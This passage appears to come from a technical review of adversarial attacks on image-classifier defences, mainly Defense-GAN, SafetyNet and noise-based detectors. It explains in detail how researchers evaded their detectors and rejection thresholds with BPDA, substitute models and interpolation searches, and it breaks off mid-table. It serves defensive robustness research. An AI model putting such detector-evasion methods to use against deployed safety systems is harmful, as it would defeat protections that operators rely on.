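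This result counts against the principle behind Defense-GAN. Projecting an image onto the generator's range helps only if the classifier correctly labels generated images that are close to real ones. The classifier mislabeled at least one such image for every digit tested, so Athalye and colleagues report 0 percent accuracy for the principle.

The same images did not fool the real system. Its search did not return to the latent vector the attacker had chosen, and the classifier correctly labeled the slightly different image that the search found. Jalal and colleagues saw the same result with faces. They had warned against relying on this effect because it comes from errors in the search rather than from a deliberate defense.

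These errors also complicate testing. A rebuilt image can differ from the original because the search stopped in the wrong place or because the original was outside the generator's range. A NeurIPS reviewer praised *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) for removing the second cause by building a version of ImageNet that consists entirely of images in a GAN's range.

### A real forward pass and an approximate backward pass

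To attack the system as built, Athalye and colleagues used backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. This is the method, mentioned above in connection with SafetyNet, of running the real defence forwards and using a simpler replacement only to compute the gradient. A purifier is supposed to return something close to its input, so the simplest replacement is the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

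∇ₓf(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

To attack Defense-GAN, the attacker rebuilds the current image with the full search, computes the classifier's gradient at the rebuilt image, and uses that gradient to update the image as it was before rebuilding. The attacker then repeats this with the updated image. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but the errors tend to average out.

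The flat-surface picture shows why this can work and why it is inefficient. Let v be the classifier's gradient at the rebuilt image, with a part v∥ along the surface and a part v⊥ perpendicular to it. The correct gradient for the whole system is v∥, but the attacker moves x by αv, where α is small. Rebuilding discards αv⊥, so the loss changes by about α‖v∥‖², which is never negative. The step therefore does not lower the loss, but it uses some of the perturbation budget on αv⊥, which has no effect. If v pointed in a random direction and the surface had 128 dimensions, v∥ would be about 40 percent as long as v.

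BPDA reduced accuracy to 55 percent, and the largest ℓ2 distance among the successful images was about 4.0. A distance of 4.0 spread evenly over an image would change each pixel by about 14 percent of its range. Athalye and colleagues found that seven defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and Defense-GAN was the only one of the seven they did not count as completely broken. In their 2018 conference slides, they wrote that they could break it "only partially" and suggested it as a challenge for other researchers.

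The 55 percent figure is an upper limit on the robustness of the real system at this budget, and there was reason to think a better attack would lower it. Chen and colleagues found that BPDA worked badly when the generator had few latent numbers. On the simplified task of telling 3s from 5s, BPDA needed a mean ℓ2 distance of 7.13 with 32 latent numbers and 11.60 with 8, while their own attack needed 5.57 and 5.76. (They scale pixels from −1 to 1, which doubles all distances compared with a 0-to-1 scale.) Their explanation is that BPDA assumes the adversarial image is close to the generator's range, which is less true for a weaker generator. Similarly, in the flat-surface picture, fewer latent numbers mean that more of each step is wasted.

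Their attack computes a gradient through the search but keeps the calculation short. It runs the search to z*, takes five steps uphill and five back down, and differentiates only through the downhill steps. In the recursion above, this keeps the most recent effects of x and drops the older ones, which is a good approximation when old effects shrink quickly.

Chen and colleagues also found that many of the images Defense-GAN rebuilt from their adversarial images were ambiguous shapes that belonged to no class. They conclude that the latent space has "holes", vectors from which the generator produces images unlike its training data. Requiring z* to look like a typical random vector did not remove these holes.

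### The overpowered attack

Jalal and colleagues approached the problem by asking what any successful attack on an ideal version of the system would imply. Suppose the detector accepts an image only if its ℓ2 distance from the rebuilt version is at most r. Let x be a clean image that the detector accepts, let x′ be an accepted adversarial image within distance ε of x, and let G(z) and G(z′) be their rebuilt versions. By the triangle inequality,

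‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ r + ε + r

Every successful attack therefore produces two generated images within 2r + ε of each other that the classifier treats differently. The attack looks for such pairs directly:

maximise ‖C(G(z)) − C(G(z′))‖² subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2r + ε

where C gives the classifier's label probabilities. They call it "overpowered" because the attacker may choose both images and does not have to start from a real one. If no such pair exists, no attack can work. A stricter detector, with a smaller r, also leaves fewer pairs to find.

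The existence of a pair proves much less, because a continuous generator can gradually turn a picture of a man into one of a woman. A gender classifier has to change its label at some point in between, and two nearly identical images on either side of that point will have different labels. The attack's objective partly accounts for this by favoring pairs with a large difference in the classifier's probabilities. On CelebA, 93 percent of the pairs the attack found were close enough to count, and 57 percent of those had different labels. But the images often combined features of both genders, and people could not always tell which label was right.

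A test on real images avoids some of this ambiguity. In a later version of their paper, Jalal and colleagues took each MNIST test image x and searched for one latent vector z:

maximise E_τ[ℒ(C(G(z) + στ/‖τ‖), y)] subject to ‖G(z) − x‖ ≤ 4.0

Here y is the correct label, and ℒ is the highest logit of any wrong label minus the logit of y, so ℒ is positive when the classifier is wrong. The budget matches the largest distance in the BPDA attack. The vector τ is random noise rescaled to length σ, and E_τ is the average over 100 samples of τ.

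This attack differs from the earlier search inside the generator's range mainly in its use of noise. The earlier search could find an image that the classifier mislabelled only by a narrow margin, so even a tiny error in rebuilding it restored the right label. Averaging over noise favours an image whose nearby images are also mislabelled, so the attack still works if Defense-GAN rebuilds one of those instead.

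With σ = 0.5, the attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3 percent on the 10,000 test images. This version of the defence, which Athalye and colleagues had attacked earlier, uses 20,000 search steps and 20 restarts. The original design uses far fewer search steps, so its results vary more between runs. Against the original, Jalal and colleagues tried six larger values of σ, from 1 to 3.5, for each image and reduced accuracy to 5 percent. If they picked the best σ from single runs of the randomised defence, a fresh run might restore a few correct labels, but too few to make the defence effective.

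So Defense-GAN failed in implementation as well as in principle, and the gap between 55 and 3 percent came from the attack. The attack's budget was nearly three times the mean distance needed to fool the undefended classifier, and some of the altered digits may be hard for people to read. Neither group reports how accuracy falls as the budget grows, so it is unclear how well the real system resists smaller changes.

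### Training on the pairs

Jalal and colleagues also used the pairs to train more robust classifiers. The pairs need no labels, because the aim is for the classifier to treat both images in a pair alike. On MNIST, they started with a classifier trained using Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training method. They found 50 pairs, took one training step to bring the predictions for each pair closer together, and then resumed adversarial training for five passes through the data. They repeated this cycle about ten times.

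The table gives percent accuracy under 100-step PGD. All three classifiers were trained against attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. TRADES is another form of adversarial training.

| Training method | ℓ2 budget 1.5 | ℓ2 budget 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 89.9 | 75.9 |
| TRADES | 91.8 | 68.9 |
| Adversarial training with pairs | 96.3 | 95.2 |

These classifiers take the original image as input and do not use Defense-GAN, so the gain is not evidence that projection works. Jalal and colleagues suggest that training on the pairs moves the classifier away from a solution that overfits the training images. Before this extra training, the classifier resisted nearly every attack on training images but only about 90 percent of those on test images.

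In the right-hand column, raising the budget by two-thirds lowered the new classifier's accuracy by only about one percentage point, although it had never trained against changes that large. Jalal and colleagues present this as a strength, but it also resembles the warning sign in which a larger budget barely helps the attacker. All the attacks compared here were PGD, so a test that doesn't depend on gradients would help show whether the classifier is robust or the attacks are failing.

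The CelebA experiments kept the projection step. Training on pairs reduced the share of pairs with different labels from 57 to 22 percent. It also raised accuracy from 84 to 90 percent on clean faces and from 70 to 84 percent under PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.05. The CelebA results do not include the noise-averaged attack that defeated Defense-GAN on MNIST.

### Would the images pass the detector?

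Neither Athalye and colleagues nor Jalal and colleagues compared their adversarial images' reconstruction errors with Defense-GAN's threshold θ. The reasoning behind the overpowered attack includes a rejection limit, but the 3 and 5 percent figures come from a system that accepts every image. The rate of undetected errors is therefore unknown for all these attacks.

The noise-averaged attack would probably evade the detector better than BPDA. Its images are inside the generator range, so a perfect search would give them a reconstruction error of zero, lower than that of most clean digits. The real search would leave some error, as it does for clean digits, but the images would probably still pass unless their latent vectors were unusually hard to find. BPDA images may not pass, because the wasted part of each step, v⊥, moves them away from the generator range, and the detector measures that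 distance.

An attacker could correct for this without much trouble, because the detector's score is easier to differentiate than the classifier's output. At the end of a successful search, a small change in z* has almost no effect on the reconstruction error. The attacker can therefore treat z* as fixed:

∇ₓ‖G(z*) − x‖² ≈ 2(x − G(z*))

Alirezaei and Tasdizen make a similar observation about their own classifier, which chooses the label whose generated image comes closest to the input. They note that its gradient stays usable because x appears directly in the score. For Defense-GAN, the attacker could add a penalty for exceeding the threshold and minimise

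‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z*)) + d · max(‖G(z*) − x′‖² − θ, 0)

using BPDA for the middle term and the formula above for the last. Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet had the same three parts.

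## One attack tested on both SafetyNet and Defense-GAN

The full-knowledge attacks on Defense-GAN ignored its detector, and Lu and colleagues tested SafetyNet only with their own attacks. In 2018, Hashemi and colleagues attacked both systems with stochastic substitute training, which does not use its target's gradients. To succeed, an image had to fool the classifier and get past the detector. The attack succeeded on 98 of 100 images against their version of SafetyNet and on all 100 against Defense-GAN. Both tests used MNIST digits and set no limit on how much an image could change.

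### What the attacker sees

The attacker can submit any image and see the classifier's logits and the detector's output. In the SafetyNet test, the detector's output was a probability rather than a yes or no. The attacker knows that there is a detector, but doesn't know the parameters of the classifier or the detector, or which layer SafetyNet's detector takes its input from.

This is grey-box access. Many deployed systems would not expose their logits, and Hashemi and colleagues accept that black-box attacks may be more practical. They recommend their method mainly for testing defences that hide their gradients.

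They also say the attacker needs no training data, but their attacker has all 10,000 MNIST test images, which come from the same source as the training images and serve much the same purpose.

### Learning from noisy copies

The attacker makes several copies of each image and adds random noise, a little to some copies and a lot to others. The attacker sends these copies to the target system, records the logits, and trains a substitute model to reproduce them. The training loss is

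(1/N) Σᵢ (1/K) Σⱼ [Zⱼ(xᵢ + rᵢ) − Sⱼ(xᵢ + rᵢ)]²

Here Zⱼ is the target's logit for label j, Sⱼ is the substitute's, and rᵢ is the noise added to image xᵢ. There are N noisy images and K labels.

Logits can reveal small effects that are lost in probabilities. If one of two labels has a logit 20 higher than the other's and noise raises the difference to 21, its probability rises from 0.999999998 to 0.9999999992. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds both probabilities to 1, so the substitute would learn nothing from the change.

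The noise teaches the substitute how the target's logits change around each image. If the noise is small and has variance s² at every pixel, the average squared error near an image x is approximately

‖Z(x) − S(x)‖² + s²‖∇Z(x) − ∇S(x)‖²

The first term is small when the two models agree on x, and the second is small when their gradients agree. Training on noisy copies therefore pushes the substitute's gradients towards the target's gradients, which the attacker cannot see. Without noise, s² is zero and the second term disappears.

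The method can also find a useful slope where the target's own gradient is zero, as it is after SafetyNet's rounding step. Suppose noise spreads a hidden unit's output evenly between 0.6 and 1.2, and SafetyNet rounds it to 0 below 1 and to 1 above. A straight line fitted to the rounded values has a slope of about 2.2. The slope is positive because a larger output makes a 1 more likely, and a smooth substitute can learn this kind of trend.

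Hashemi and colleagues use several noise levels because the attacker does not know how robust the target is. Noise that is too weak may barely change the target's outputs, while noise that is too strong may lead the attack to change images more than necessary.

An experiment on an undefended MNIST classifier measured the benefit of noise. Using 2,100 copies of each of 100 test images, one substitute was trained on copies with noise and another on copies without it. Attacks based on the substitute trained with noise changed images by a mean ℓ2 distance of 1.57, about half the 3.10 for the other substitute. A Carlini-Wagner attack with full access to the classifier needed 1.25, so the attack trained with noise required about 26 percent more change.

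### Searching on the substitute and checking on the target

The attacker now runs a Carlini-Wagner attack on the substitute. In this version the constant c multiplies the distance instead of the loss, so lowering c allows a larger change to the input.

After every step, the attacker sends the current image to the real system. The attacker lowers c until an image succeeds, then saves that image and raises c to look for a closer one. After 300 steps, the search restarts with a larger κ so that its images are more likely to transfer to the target. Three runs allow up to 900 checks for each original image.

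An imperfect substitute can still be useful because the attacker checks which images succeed on the real system. The substitute only has to provide good directions for changing the images. But the attacker needs many queries. The SafetyNet attack used at least 70,000 noisy images for training, and attacking 100 digits could take another 90,000 queries.

### SafetyNet

Hashemi and colleagues built their version of SafetyNet on an MNIST classifier that was 99.15 percent accurate. Lu and colleagues had not tested the design on MNIST. The detector read a hidden layer of 2,048 ReLUs and sorted each output into one of four bins, using the quartiles of the layer's positive outputs as thresholds. It replaced each output with the midpoint of its bin and passed the result to an SVM with an RBF kernel. Hashemi and colleagues trained the SVM with adversarial versions of 5,000 training images and report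 that it was 95.15 percent accurate on the MNIST test set.

They trained two substitutes for the classifier and one for the detector. The substitute detector worked directly from pixels, because the attacker did not know which layer the real one used. Hashemi and colleagues do not give a formula for combining the substitutes in the search. They do list what each candidate had to achieve on the real system:

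1. The classifier gives the wrong label.
2. The second-highest label probability is less than 0.25 times the highest.
3. The SVM accepts the image as legitimate.

The attack started from the first 100 images that the classifier labelled correctly and the SVM accepted. It succeeded on 98 of them, at a mean ℓ2 distance of 3.37. All 98 adversarial images passed all three checks, so they count as undetected errors.

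Lu and colleagues had expected the last two checks to conflict, and their own joint ℓ2 attack on CIFAR-10 produced only 7.3 percent undetected errors. The new result comes from a different dataset and a different version of SafetyNet, so the attack accounts for only part of the gap. But it shows that, at least on MNIST, the two checks do not conflict enough to stop an attacker who searches for images that pass both.

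The attack had to change the images a lot. A distance of 3.37 spread evenly over an image changes each pixel by 12 percent of its range. That distance is about 2.1 times the 1.57 that the same method needed on an undefended MNIST classifier, and 2.7 times the 1.25 that the full-access attack needed. The undefended classifier was a separate model, so these ratios only roughly show how much SafetyNet increased the distance.

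Some of the extra distance may come from errors in the substitute detector. Carlini and Wagner's full-access attacks on two earlier MNIST detectors needed only 10 to 13 percent more distance than attacks with no detector to evade. A BPDA attack on SafetyNet would show how much of the extra distance the defence itself causes, but nobody seems to have published one.

### Defense-GAN

For Defense-GAN, Hashemi and colleagues trained the generator with the published code and used the original 200 search steps and 10 restarts. Their classifier was 99.26 percent accurate on clean digits and 97.13 percent on rebuilt ones.

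They also had to choose the rejection threshold θ, because Samangouei and colleagues had plotted results for many thresholds without recommending one. They set θ to 0.0536, the largest reconstruction error among the 9,713 clean test images that the system labelled correctly, so the detector accepted all of those images.

The first attack used the same method as the attack on SafetyNet, but with noise of up to ±1.05 per pixel. It was slow because every query made Defense-GAN run its search. At the speed Samangouei and colleagues reported, rebuilding the 70,000 noisy training images would take about 13 hours on one graphics card. Hashemi and colleagues attacked 15 digits and succeeded on 12 (80 percent), at a mean ℓ2 distance of 4.00. With so few images, the true success rate could plausibly be from 52 to 96 percent.

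They suspect that the generator weakened the attack by removing much of the noise. Very different noisy images could then produce nearly the same rebuilt image and logits, leaving the substitute little to learn from. Defense-GAN's random starting points probably made the substitute even harder to train, because the logits could also change between runs on the same image.

The second attack avoided this problem by training an ordinary classifier on the MNIST test images instead of copying Defense-GAN. The attacker used the correct labels and added fresh noise of up to ±0.95 per pixel in each of 20 training passes, then searched for adversarial images on this classifier. To save time, the attacker first tested each candidate on a version of Defense-GAN with only 30 search steps and one starting point, then tested the ones that fooled it on the full version.

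For each digit, the attack tried the second, third and fourth most likely labels and kept the closest successful image. It succeeded on all 100 digits, at a mean ℓ2 distance of 3.23. Reconstruction errors averaged 0.0157, with a maximum of 0.0431. These were all below θ, so all 100 images were undetected errors.

The noise probably helped because it hides fine detail, so the classifier has to rely on the broad shapes of strokes. An attack then has to change those shapes to fool the classifier, and a generator trained on digits is more likely to preserve a changed stroke than scattered specks.

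In their conference slides, Hashemi and colleagues call the second attack "a true black box attack". This slightly overstates the case, because the attacker used the original classifier's scores to choose the target labels. An outsider also could not ask the defender to run the quicker version of the search, though that version only saved time.

### Why one run was not enough

Defense-GAN's starts are random, so an image that fools it once may get the right label on the next run. For the second attack, Hashemi and colleagues therefore counted an image as a success only if it fooled the system three times in a row.

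This test is weak when a search tries many candidates. An altered image that fools Defense-GAN on 30 percent of runs has only a 2.7 percent chance of doing so three times in a row. But if an attacker tries 100 such images and their results are independent, there is about a 94 percent chance that at least one will pass all three runs. The attacker would keep that image even though it fails 70 percent of the time. Hashemi and colleagues do not report new runs on the final images, so the success rate for a single later submission may be below 100 percent.

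They used a stricter test on random feature nullification, a defence that sets a random half of an image's pixels to zero before classifying it. They ran each altered image through the defended classifier 100 times. The attack succeeded on every digit. The mean ℓ2 distance was 2.13 when an image had to fool the classifier more than 50 times, and 2.96 when it had to do so more than 90 times. A stricter test on Defense-GAN might also have required larger changes.

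### Two attacks with less access

Hashemi and colleagues compared their method with two black-box attacks. Samangouei and colleagues used the first, by Papernot and colleagues, in their own black-box tests. It trains the substitute on the 150 starting images and on new images, which the attacker makes with changes expected to affect the substitute's output. Hashemi and colleagues ran six rounds of this training.

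In the second, by Liu and colleagues, the attacker trains four separate classifiers and looks for an image that gets the chosen wrong label when their probabilities are averaged. The attacker does not query the target. A constant λ sets the penalty for distance from the original image, so a smaller λ allows larger changes.

The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded, with the mean ℓ2 distance of the successful images in brackets. Hashemi and colleagues state that an image from the Papernot attack counted as a success only if it also got past the detector. They presumably used the same rule for the Liu attack.

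| Attack | Setting | SafetyNet | Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | ε = 0.3 | 0 | 7 (6.25) |
| Papernot and colleagues | ε = 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Liu and colleagues | λ = 0.1 | 0 | 1 (1.62) |
| Liu and colleagues | λ = 0.01 | 2 (3.83) | 10 (2.78) |
| Liu and colleagues | λ = 0.001 | 17 (5.58) | 18 (6.33) |
| Liu and colleagues | λ = 0.0001 | 17 (6.26) | Not tested |

Both defences failed on nearly every image under the stronger attack, which changed the images less on average than the black-box attacks did at their highest success rates. A designer who tested only with the black-box attacks might think that both defences worked well.

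Much of the new method's improvement over the black-box attacks could come from noise training and repeated checks rather than from copying the target's logits. The new method could test hundreds of candidates for each image on the real system, while the black-box attacks had no such feedback while altering an image. The most successful attack on Defense-GAN also did not copy the target's logits. Giving the Liu attack the same number of checks would have made the comparison fairer.

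In the Papernot attack on Defense-GAN at ε = 0.5, 92 of 100 images fooled the classifier, but the detector rejected all 92. At ε = 0.3, seven images fooled the classifier and got past the detector, so the smaller perturbation was more effective against the classifier and detector together.

### What the threshold could catch

The value of θ explains these results only if the reconstruction error is an average over pixels. Samangouei and colleagues write the score as a sum of squared differences, ‖G(z*) − x‖², but also call it a mean squared error. If 0.0536 were a sum, the largest allowed ℓ2 distance between an image and its rebuilt version would be √0.0536, or about 0.23, a surprisingly close match for the worst of 9,713 rebuilt digits. The code for a later variant of Defense-GAN, Inv-GAN's *whitebox.py* (2019), uses a mean, which makes a mean more likely here too.

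An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a mean of 0.0536 corresponds to a total of 784 × 0.0536, or 42.0. The detector therefore accepts an image if its ℓ2 distance from the rebuilt version is at most √42.0, or 6.48.

The next table compares, on the same scale, how far each attack moved images from their originals. The detector measures something slightly different.

| Attack on Defense-GAN | Mean ℓ2 distance | Squared distance per pixel | Result |
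|---|---|---|---|
| Second attack by Hashemi and colleagues | 3.23 | 0.013 | 100 of 100 undetected |
| Papernot attack, ε = 0.3 | 6.25 | 0.050 | 7 of 100 undetected |
| Papernot attack, ε = 0.5 | About 10.4 | About 0.138 | 92 of 100 misclassified, all detected |

The distance of about 10.4 for ε = 0.5 is an estimate, found by multiplying the average distance for successful images at ε = 0.3, which was 6.25, by 0.5/0.3. Changing every pixel by the full 0.3 would give a distance of 8.4. The average was lower, presumably because many pixels were already black or white and could not move further.

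If the generator's range were a flat 128-dimensional surface and the perturbation pointed in a random direction, rebuilding the image would remove about 84 percent of the perturbation's squared length. The detector measures this removed part as reconstruction error. At ε = 0.5 it is about 0.116 per pixel, more than twice θ. At ε = 0.3 it is about 0.042, just under θ, so the result depends on how well the generator could rebuild the original digit. This estimate is consistent with the test results, in which the detector caught every misclassified image at ε = 0.5 and missed a few at ε = 0.3.

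The images from the second attack were much easier for the detector to accept. By the triangle inequality, a perturbation of length 3.23 can move an image at most 3.23 further from any generated image. If a clean digit was within 6.48 − 3.23 = 3.25 of its rebuilt version, the altered digit is still within 6.48 of that same version, and the detector must accept it unless the search does worse on the altered digit. This is true for a perturbation in any direction, so a typical attack could pass without trying to evade the detector.

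A stricter threshold would have caught some of these images. θ came from the largest error among 9,713 clean digits, so one badly rebuilt digit determined it. Hashemi and colleagues do not report results at other thresholds, but the average error limits how many images a stricter one could reject. If 53 of the 100 images had errors above 0.03, the average would be at least 0.0159, above the reported 0.0157. A threshold of 0.03 would therefore have rejected at most 52 images and left at least 48 undetected. An attacker who knew the new threshold could also search again for images that pass it.

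### How far the results go

The SafetyNet result is less certain than the Defense-GAN result because Hashemi and colleagues attacked their own version of SafetyNet. They write that the attack works for any choice of rounding thresholds, but they report only one. They also do not give the width of the SVM's kernel. A wider kernel would make the detector's score vary more smoothly, and so be easier for a substitute to copy.

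MNIST's simplicity probably helps the defender more than the attacker, since several earlier detectors, and Defense-GAN itself, did worse on CIFAR-10. However, a substitute detector might be harder to train on larger images, and nobody has shown that this method defeats SafetyNet on ImageNet.

The method also works beyond MNIST. Hashemi and colleagues used it on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier with thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a string of 0s and 1s and so has no useful gradient. With one substitute, the attack succeeded on 96 to 99 percent of images at a mean ℓ2 distance of about 3.5. With four substitutes, it succeeded on all 100 images at a mean distance of 2.79. These are large changes for CIFAR-10, where the common ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 distance of at most 1.7.

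The attacks on SafetyNet and Defense-GAN had no perturbation budget either, so their success rates mean little without the distances, and Hashemi and colleagues give only the means. Jalal and colleagues reached a 97 percent success rate against Defense-GAN within a distance limit of about 4.0, which Athalye and colleagues also used. The mean of 3.23 from Hashemi and colleagues guarantees only that at least 20 of their 100 images were within that limit. The true number is probably much higher, but the mean is not enough to tell whether their attack matches the 97 percent rate.

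The similar distances for the two systems, 3.37 and 3.23, do not show that the systems are equally robust, because the attacks used different substitutes and the detectors accepted different shares of clean images. Defense-GAN's threshold rejected no clean image that the system labelled correctly, while SafetyNet's detector was correct about 95 percent of the time. A fair comparison would set both detectors to the same false-positive rate and count undetected errors at several perturbation budgets.

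### Later tests

Later work has done little to fill these gaps. *Defense-VAE* (2018), which replaces Defense-GAN's slow search with a single pass through an encoder and decoder, reports about 30 percent better accuracy than Defense-GAN on Fashion-MNIST under black-box attack. But the Defense-GAN figures come from the original paper, so the comparison doesn't show how Defense-GAN performs against stronger attacks.

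SafetyNet has received even less attention. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes it as "relatively robust" to Type II attacks, four years after Hashemi and colleagues reported a 98 percent success rate. No later test seems to count undetected errors for either system when the attacker has full knowledge of both the classifier and the detector.

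## Detectors that set the attacker conflicting demands

SafetyNet's designers expected attackers to face a trade-off between a confident wrong label and a normal-looking activation pattern. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, based a detector on a similar trade-off. The detector runs two tests on each image, and they argue that an adversarial image can pass one only by failing the other. Their own attack seemed to confirm this, but a few months later a simpler attack got nearly every image past both tests.

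### The two tests

The first test checks whether the classifier's answer survives random noise. If h(x) is the list of label probabilities for an image x, the detector adds Gaussian noise η to the pixel values and computes

Δ = ‖h(x) − h(x + η)‖₁

This is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. The detector rejects the image if Δ is above a threshold.

The second test checks how easily an attack can change the label. The detector runs PGD on the image, counts the steps until the label changes, and rejects the image if the count is too high. It does this once with a chosen target label and once accepting any change of label.

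Rejecting images for being hard to attack makes sense because natural images are easy to attack. Hu and colleagues cite theoretical arguments that in high-dimensional spaces, almost every natural image is close to a boundary with another label. Natural images also withstand random noise, because the mislabelled regions around them are so sparse that noise rarely lands in one.

A simplified example with a flat boundary shows how both can be true. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each number, as the detector does, moves the picture an ℓ2 distance of about 39, but typically only about 0.1 in any one direction. If the boundary is 0.5 away, the noise has to move the picture five standard deviations towards it to cross it, which almost never happens. A single PGD step that changes each number by 0.005 can move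 the picture as much as 1.9 towards the boundary, which is enough to cross it.

Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial images cannot imitate this. An attack that stops just past the boundary produces an image that noise easily pushes back to the right label. An attacker can search for an image that survives noise, but the search moves it deep into the wrong label's region, and PGD then needs many steps to get it out. Hu's team ran such an attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. After about 100 attack steps, the adversarial images' Δ values began to overlap with those of natural images, but at about the same point, the number of steps PGD needed to change their labels started to become unusually high.

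The flat-boundary example also shows a gap in the argument. An adversarial image 0.5 past the boundary is as far from it as a natural image 0.5 before it, so it would pass both tests. The tests exclude all adversarial images only if none is both far enough inside the wrong label's region to keep its label under noise and close enough to the boundary to cross it in a few steps. Whether such images exist depends on the shape of that region, and Hu and colleagues' evidence about the shape came from attacks that might have missed them.

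### The designers' own attack

To attack the whole system, Hu and colleagues minimised a sum of four losses:

λL₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄

L₁ falls as the classifier moves towards the chosen wrong label, and L₂ is the average change in its probabilities when noise is added. L₃ and L₄ are for the step-count test. L₃ is low if one gradient step towards a random other label nearly reaches that label, and L₄ is low if one step away from the current label changes the label. The weight λ was 2 on ImageNet and 3 on CIFAR-10, enough to fool the classifier on almost every image. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.1, about three times the common 8/255.

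The table shows the percentage of attacked ImageNet pictures that each test caught when the attack used PGD's usual loss. The learning rate sets the size of the attack's steps. Each column has a 20 percent false-positive rate, so the combined detector must use looser thresholds for its individual tests and can catch fewer pictures than one of those tests would alone.

| Learning rate | Noise test | Step-count test, chosen label | Combined detector |
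|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5 | 20.5 | 49.4 |
| 0.03 | 13.2 | 64.9 | 49.0 |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 72.4 | 61.2 |

The attacks that did better on the noise test did worse on the step-count test, as Hu and colleagues had predicted. In the worst case, the detector caught 49 percent of attacked images on ImageNet and 37 percent on CIFAR-10. The attack nearly always fooled the classifier, so about half of all attacked ImageNet images and over 60 percent of attacked CIFAR-10 images were both misclassified and undetected. At a 10 percent false-positive rate, the worst-case detection rates fell to 26 percent on ImageNet and 19 percent on CIFAR-10.

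These rates were still much better than those of Feature Squeezing, which caught almost none of the ImageNet attacks designed to evade it. That earlier detector compares the classifier's predictions before and after simplifying the image. Hu and colleagues advised against using their own detector on data like CIFAR-10, where classifiers tolerate less noise and natural images are further from the boundaries. The detector was also slow, taking about five seconds for a natural image.

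### An image that passes both tests

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences, including this one. Most of the designers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. Against Hu and colleagues' detector, Tramèr and colleagues first ran 100 steps of PGD on the classifier alone to get an image x′ with a confident wrong label. They then searched the straight line between x′ and the original image x:

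x_α = αx′ + (1 − α)x

At α = 1, the image keeps its label when noise is added but is usually too far from the boundary. Lowering α moves it back towards the original, and eventually so close to the boundary that noise changes its label. Often the image passes both tests at some value in between. Every point on the line is at least as close to the original as x′, so the search never exceeds the perturbation budget.

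Trying 1,000 values of α took several minutes per image, because the detector runs its own attack each time. This search also missed some solutions with α below 0.0001, so Tramèr and colleagues used a binary search instead. If an image passed the noise test but needed too many steps, they moved it towards the original. If it needed few steps but failed the noise test, they moved it towards x′. If it failed both tests, they started again with a new x′.

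With the same budget as in the original tests, this attack cut accuracy to 0 percent on CIFAR-10 and below 1 percent on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the images. The solutions with very small α are more doubtful, because saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase such small changes. At a budget of 0.1, an α below 0.0001 changes each pixel value by less than 0.00001. Tramèr and colleagues do not report how many images needed such a small α.

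### Why the first attack failed

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that L₁ dominated the sum of the four losses and that the other three therefore had little effect. L₃ and L₄ were also poor substitutes for the step-count test. They favor images whose label changes after one step, although the detector can accept images that need more steps.

Another problem with Hu and colleagues' code was that its PGD attack used the raw gradient of the cross-entropy loss, whereas PGD with an ℓ∞ budget normally uses only the gradient's sign. The raw gradient can be 100,000 times smaller when the classifier is confident than when two labels are nearly tied. Tramèr and colleagues looked for a fault like this because the choice of loss had made a surprisingly large difference. When attackers did not know about the detector, 8.5 percent of images made with cross-entropy escaped detection, compared with 32 percent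 of images made with a loss based on logits.

The detector counted steps using the same raw gradients, so its count depended on the classifier's confidence as well as the distance to the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with standard PGD, but they did not test that version.

A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which published the detector, had raised a different objection. Hu and colleagues had approximated the gradients of L₃ and L₄ with BPDA, but the reviewer noted that an attacker could compute them directly. In a test with direct gradients, reported in the paper's supplement, the lowest detection rate at a 20 percent false-positive rate was 54 percent, compared with 49 percent for BPDA, so the approximation was not the main reason the attack failed.

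Tramèr and colleagues also broke a related detector by Roth and colleagues. For the predicted label y and each other label i, it computes

E[zᵢ(x + η) − z_y(x + η)] + [z_y(x) − zᵢ(x)]

where z gives the logits and E is an average over the noise η. It rejects the image if the result is too large for any i. The first part is large if noise tends to change the label, and the second is large if the classifier is unusually confident. Images from an ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack are close to the boundary and have a large first part, while images from PGD have a large second part.

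Tramèr and colleagues avoided both problems by using PGD to match the logits of a natural image that had another label and already passed the detector, much as Sabour and colleagues had matched hidden activations. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, this fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17 percent of the images, compared with the 71 percent claimed in the original paper. When they also averaged the logits over noise during the search, the detector caught none.

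### Two gradients that disagree

These attacks rely on particular features of the detectors. The general-purpose approach is to minimise a weighted sum of the two losses,

L(x) + λg(x)

where L is the classifier's loss on the wrong label the attacker wants and g is the detector's score, which is below zero when the detector accepts the image. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, identify a common failure of this approach, which they call perturbation waste. The search keeps lowering one loss after it is low enough, and uses up the perturbation budget while the other condition is still unmet. Carlini and Wagner's function with N + 1 labels avoids some of this waste because its loss depends on whichever competing logit is highest.

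Suppose an image has only two pixel values. At the current point, the gradient of L is a = (4, 0) and the gradient of g is b = (−3, 3). If the attacker moves the image by −s·d, where s is small and d is a direction, L changes by −s(a·d) and g by −s(b·d). The table shows these changes for several directions.

| Method | Direction d | Change in L | Change in g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | (4, 0) | −16s | +12s |
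| Detector only | (−3, 3) | +12s | −18s |
| Sum, λ = 0.5 | (2.5, 1.5) | −10s | +3s |
| Sum, λ = 1 | (1, 3) | −4s | −6s |
| Sum, λ = 2 | (−2, 6) | +8s | −24s |
| Orthogonal step for the classifier | (2, 2) | −8s | 0 |
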